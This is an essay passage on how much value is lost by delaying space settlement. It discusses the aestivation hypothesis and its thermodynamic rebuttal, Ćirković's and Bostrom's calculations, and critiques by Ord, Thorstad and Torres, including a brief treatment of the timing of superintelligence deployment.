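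Two years later, the physicist Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel published a rebuttal, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argued that there is no reason to wait, because computers use up negentropy rather than energy, which is conserved. Negentropy is the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature.

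Landauer's formula is correct, but Sandberg and colleagues assumed that its T, the temperature of whatever receives the heat, must be that of the background radiation. The heat could instead go into something the civilization owns. Suppose it has a hot object and a cold one, a pairing that is common in today's universe. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the unwanted entropy into the cold object until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on the initial temperature difference between the objects, not on the temperature of outer space.

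Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. It can then exploit only the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky. If the matter is x times hotter than the sky, the number of bits the civilization can erase is proportional to x − 1 − ln x, which is 6.7 when x is 10 and about 992 when x is 1,000. It therefore gains by letting the difference grow. If it used up each small difference as it appeared, it would get almost nothing after the first round. With a little spare matter, however, it could postpone the need to wait by building a large insulated box, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using that as its cold object.

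Bennett and colleagues built their own model because the original paper did not specify one. Sandberg confirmed that their verbal summary of his argument was fair, but he did not endorse the model. They also left out several complications, such as the finite size of atoms and the limits of insulation, and said it was unclear whether there would still be any reason to wait under a more realistic treatment.

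Hanson made the negentropy objection on a transhumanist mailing list in June 2014, before either paper appeared. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, replied by asking how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the background radiation. He accepted that a store of something other than energy, such as angular momentum, could absorb the entropy, but he suspected that making such a store would take more resources now than in the far future. Sandberg and colleagues repeated this answer in their 2017 paper but made an exception for stores that a civilization finds "naturally untapped." The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues relies on that exception, since hot stars and cold planets already exist in nature. Sandberg and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, and Bennett and colleagues have the better argument on the thermodynamics.

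The argument by Bennett and colleagues also applies to Ćirković's 2002 estimate. The estimate assumes that computers release their heat into the background radiation at 2.73 kelvin, which Bennett and colleagues say a careful civilization should avoid because it can never get the entropy back out. Such a civilization could start computing at once but would put its waste entropy into matter it controls. Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* gives a further reason to start early. Computers waste less negentropy per operation when they run slowly, so a civilization with a fixed store of it should begin soon and compute slowly.

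Both sides agree that a civilization benefits from taking control of matter early, whether to use it or to save it. The size of the benefit depends on what energy sources it has besides starlight. Sandberg and colleagues note that a star gives off only about 0.07 percent of its mass as light over its life. If a civilization can convert the rest into energy, they write, starlight is "not a major energy waste." Their hypothesis that aliens are sleeping depends on this, because otherwise the aliens would have surrounded the stars with collectors, and astronomers would have noticed. A star like the Sun radiates about 7 parts in a trillion of its mass in a century. Even if starlight were the only usable source, a century would be one part in 100 million of the Sun's ten-billion-year life.

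Sandberg seems to judge delay by such fractions. In a later interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he described several cosmic clocks that are running down. Stars are using up the deuterium left over from the Big Bang, and in a few hundred billion years other galaxy clusters will be out of reach. But he called it "a rather slow tick, so it's not super urgent."

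## Speed, safety or staying home

### Weighing delay against risk

Other dangers during a delay may matter more than the slow loss of starlight. To account for them, Ćirković added a risk function to Θ. Once corrected, it weights each moment by the probability that the civilization survives that long. He thought the danger was greatest before a civilization expands, and delay prolongs that period, so he concluded that waiting is even worse than his estimate suggests. In a footnote, he wrote that if catastrophes usually cut off most of a civilization's possible observer-moments, this could explain why we see no aliens.

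He never put numbers into the formula, but it is easy to do. Suppose a civilization on one planet has a 1 percent chance of destruction each century, and settling space would remove that risk. After ten centuries of waiting, its chance of having survived is about 90 percent, so the delay reduces its expected achievements by almost a tenth. In the same thousand years, a star like the Sun uses up one ten-millionth of its life. In this example, the risk Ćirković left out of his estimate matters about a million times more than the lost starlight he counted.

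Bostrom's 2003 essay opened with Ćirković's estimate but reached a very different conclusion. Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about whether humanity settles space than about when. Although the estimate seems at first to be a reason for them to put faster technology ahead of almost everything else, galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

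To see why, suppose humanity has a probability p of surviving to settle space, and that the resources out there are worth V but run down steadily over T years. If settlement starts D years late, the expected value is

p × V × (1 − D/T)

A short delay therefore breaks even if it raises p by the fraction D/T. V cancels out, so the result is the same whether a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives or 10⁴⁶. If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, reducing risk by one percentage point offsets a delay of 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If T is ten billion years, it offsets a delay of 100 million years.

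The loss looks even smaller with Ćirković's own inputs. He put the ordinary matter in the Local Supercluster at 10¹⁵ solar masses. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so this matter could supply about 10⁶⁰ joules if all of it were fuel. A century of starlight is roughly one part in 10¹² of that. But his mass is too high. Modern estimates put the supercluster's total mass at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ solar masses, of which about five-sixths is dark matter, which cannot undergo fusion. With the corrected mass and a more realistic brightness of 3 × 10¹² times the Sun's, a century of starlight uses about one part in 10¹¹ of the available energy.

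That calculation assumes a civilization can burn gas that would never have formed stars. *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources), gives a less generous figure. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its resources probably decay by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. A decade's delay would then lose at most about a billionth of the total, while a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe over the same decade would lose an expected thousandth.

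Ćirković and Bostrom could agree on all this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do. Hurrying into space makes people safer if the main danger is having only one planet, but it may increase the danger if the main threat is the powerful technologies that people would develop on the way.

### People alive now

Bostrom made an exception for person-affecting views, on which we owe something to people who exist or will exist anyway, but failing to create more people is no loss. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, extinction is bad on such a view mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each person. Bostrom compared this to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some people alive now would live long enough to benefit, perhaps because medicine will stop aging. They could gain enormously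 from settlement but might die of old age waiting for it, so someone who holds a person-affecting view must balance speed against safety.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to this view and applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it at once increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

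Bostrom also considered delaying launch while safety research reduces the risk. By his simplest formula, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. Someone who counts all future generations should wait much longer. With the same risk, no other dangers, and cosmic resources that run down over 10 billion years, a wait of about 180 years gives the future its highest expected value. If humanity also faces a 1 percent risk per century from other causes that superintelligence would remove, the best wait is about 50 years.

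Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning developers should build the technology quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully. He still cites the 2003 essay as showing that very long delays can be best if future generations count. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says his new analysis of that case "might never get done." The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent.

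### From late expansion to no expansion

Longtermists, who see improving the very long-run future as a key moral priority, adopted Bostrom's conclusion but changed the meaning of his phrase "astronomical waste." According to the EA Forum page, they usually mean the loss if humanity never expands, or expands badly, rather than Bostrom's original meaning, the loss from expanding late. Carl Shulman, for example, used it in 2012 for the loss if an asteroid killed everyone. The abstract of Bostrom's 2015 talk *Astronomical stakes* uses "the astronomical waste argument" to mean the case for putting existential risk first.

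The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares speed and safety more generally. He draws a graph of humanity's value at each moment, v, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by δt years shifts the curve to the left. If humanity will end on a fixed date, the gain is about

(v_end − v_now) × δt

because people skip δt years at today's level and get δt extra years at the final level. If faster progress also brings the end forward by δt, the change is −v_now × δt. People lose some time at today's level and get nothing in return. In neither case does the result depend directly on how long humanity lasts.

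The value of reducing a near-term risk depends on how long humanity could last, since the reduction adds a fraction of the future's total value. In Ord's example, humanity lasts a million years if it survives the present. Getting everywhere one year sooner is then worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

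Ord treats Bostrom's 2003 case as a temporary advance, in which people reach their full scale sooner but the stars still burn out on the same schedule. Ćirković's estimate fits this description too, and such an advance makes hurrying worthwhile if nothing else changes. But Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) points out that if some future technology is going to destroy humanity, advancing all progress by a year also brings the end a year closer. Ord does not claim to know which kind of ending is more likely, but he says people who praise progress rarely consider the question.

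### Is there an astronomical future to protect?

The cases for safety and for speed both assume that humanity has an enormous future to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief, common among longtermists, that existential risk is very high.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20 percent per century, this is only four times the value of the present century, because humanity probably will not last long. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so even removing it completely is worth only as much as one century. Thorstad also tried models in which later centuries are worth more. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

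| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| As the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5,000,000v |

The value becomes astronomical only when the risk is low. Thorstad raises this objection to work on safety, but it applies equally to Ćirković's argument for speed. Light takes more than 100 million years to cross the supercluster, and if the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity's chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about one in 5 billion.

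Thorstad thinks the best way out is the "time of perils" hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The length of this period matters a great deal because, at 20 percent risk per century, humanity has a 33 percent chance of surviving five centuries but only a 1 percent chance of surviving twenty. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Settling space is one possible reason to believe it, which fits Ćirković's claim that unexpanded civilizations are fragile. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer."

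Another reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, appeals to uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. Even a modest chance of a safe future makes a large difference. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after this century, then cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about 200 centuries like ours, rather than a tenth of one.

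This seems to be the best answer to Thorstad, because a 1 percent chance is not small enough to dismiss. But it requires the risk to stay extremely low for a very long time, and nobody has experience of that. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues against a related paper in which Thorstad accuses longtermists of three mathematical mistakes.

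### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković also studied risk. In 2008 he and Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of specialists' essays on dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. Two years later he, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Anthropic Shadow* in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that the historical record makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody can find traces on their own planet of a disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

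Suppose that a disaster strikes a planet with probability P, and that if it does, observers still exist there later with probability Q. Among planets with observers, the fraction that have had the disaster is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and only 50 of those have observers later. Of the 550 planets with observers, 9 percent have the disaster in their past. Observers who took this as the true rate would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

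The philosopher Teruji Thomas denied that the record is biased in this way in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The answer depends largely on whether your own existence counts as evidence. Suppose we compare the dangerous case above with a safer one in which P is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have observers and no disaster in their past in the dangerous case, and 900 do in the safer case. If your existence counts, finding no disaster favors the safer case by 900 to 500, as it would for an outsider who could inspect every planet. If you take your existence for granted, the comparison is between 500 out of 550 and 900 out of 910, so finding no disaster is only weak evidence for the safer case.

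If the anthropic shadow is real, natural disasters are a stronger reason to leave Earth than we would infer from the record of past disasters. Even without it, they are a stronger reason than the starlight lost by waiting. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of 10⁻⁸ per year for the risk that an asteroid causes human extinction. That is one in a million per century, a hundred times the fraction of the Sun's life that passes in a century.

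### Is expansion itself dangerous?

All these arguments treat spreading into space as a good outcome. Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that it would probably be a disaster. Settlers on different worlds would become different species, with their own cultures, politics and religions. With no common ruler, they would live in constant fear of one another. Torres took this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government as a state of war. Some settlers might also run simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffer, or build weapons able to destroy galaxies.

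Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection should lose it. But Hobbes's argument does not require aggressive instincts, because two peaceful groups may still fight if neither can be sure what the other intends and both think it safer to strike first.

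His argument that interstellar war would be impractical is stronger. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, defenders would have time to prepare, and billions of undefended stars would make plunder pointless. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in more than 3,000 Suns, and tens of millions of years. But an attacker could cause terrible suffering just by destroying the places where people live.

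Ćirković also objects that Torres treats very different projects alike. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars and years to reach the nearest stars, delays that an ancient empire could have managed. Only settlement on the scale of a galaxy or more would isolate people as thoroughly as Torres fears. This is a good defense of a colony on Mars, but Ćirković's estimate of how much is lost by delaying settlement depends on settling the whole supercluster.

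He adds that people on Earth will become more diverse too, and that Torres's reasoning would therefore justify suppressing diversity here, by force if necessary. He calls this conclusion repugnant. But Torres was worried about diversity without a common government, and people on one planet can share a government more easily than people in different galaxies.

Finally, Ćirković warns that if humans stay home, aliens may take the resources instead. He finds it plausible that intelligent life is reasonably common. But his original estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives assumed that humanity was the first technological civilization in the supercluster. If others use the starlight, much of it will not go to waste, and the estimate is too high.

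Ćirković ends by saying that he is not defending "maxipok," Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome, or any other rule that judges actions only by their consequences. He says duties, virtues or rights could also justify settling space. This makes his case less dependent on counting lives, but also less urgent, since the count made a century's delay look like such a great loss.

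Some effective altruists now share Torres's worry. The EA Forum page lists a 2025 post titled *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) answers a different group of critics, who object when space enthusiasts say "we" to mean all of humanity. He compares settling space to eradicating smallpox, which was good for the whole species. But nobody had reason to fear that eradicating smallpox would lead the people it saved to go to war with one another.
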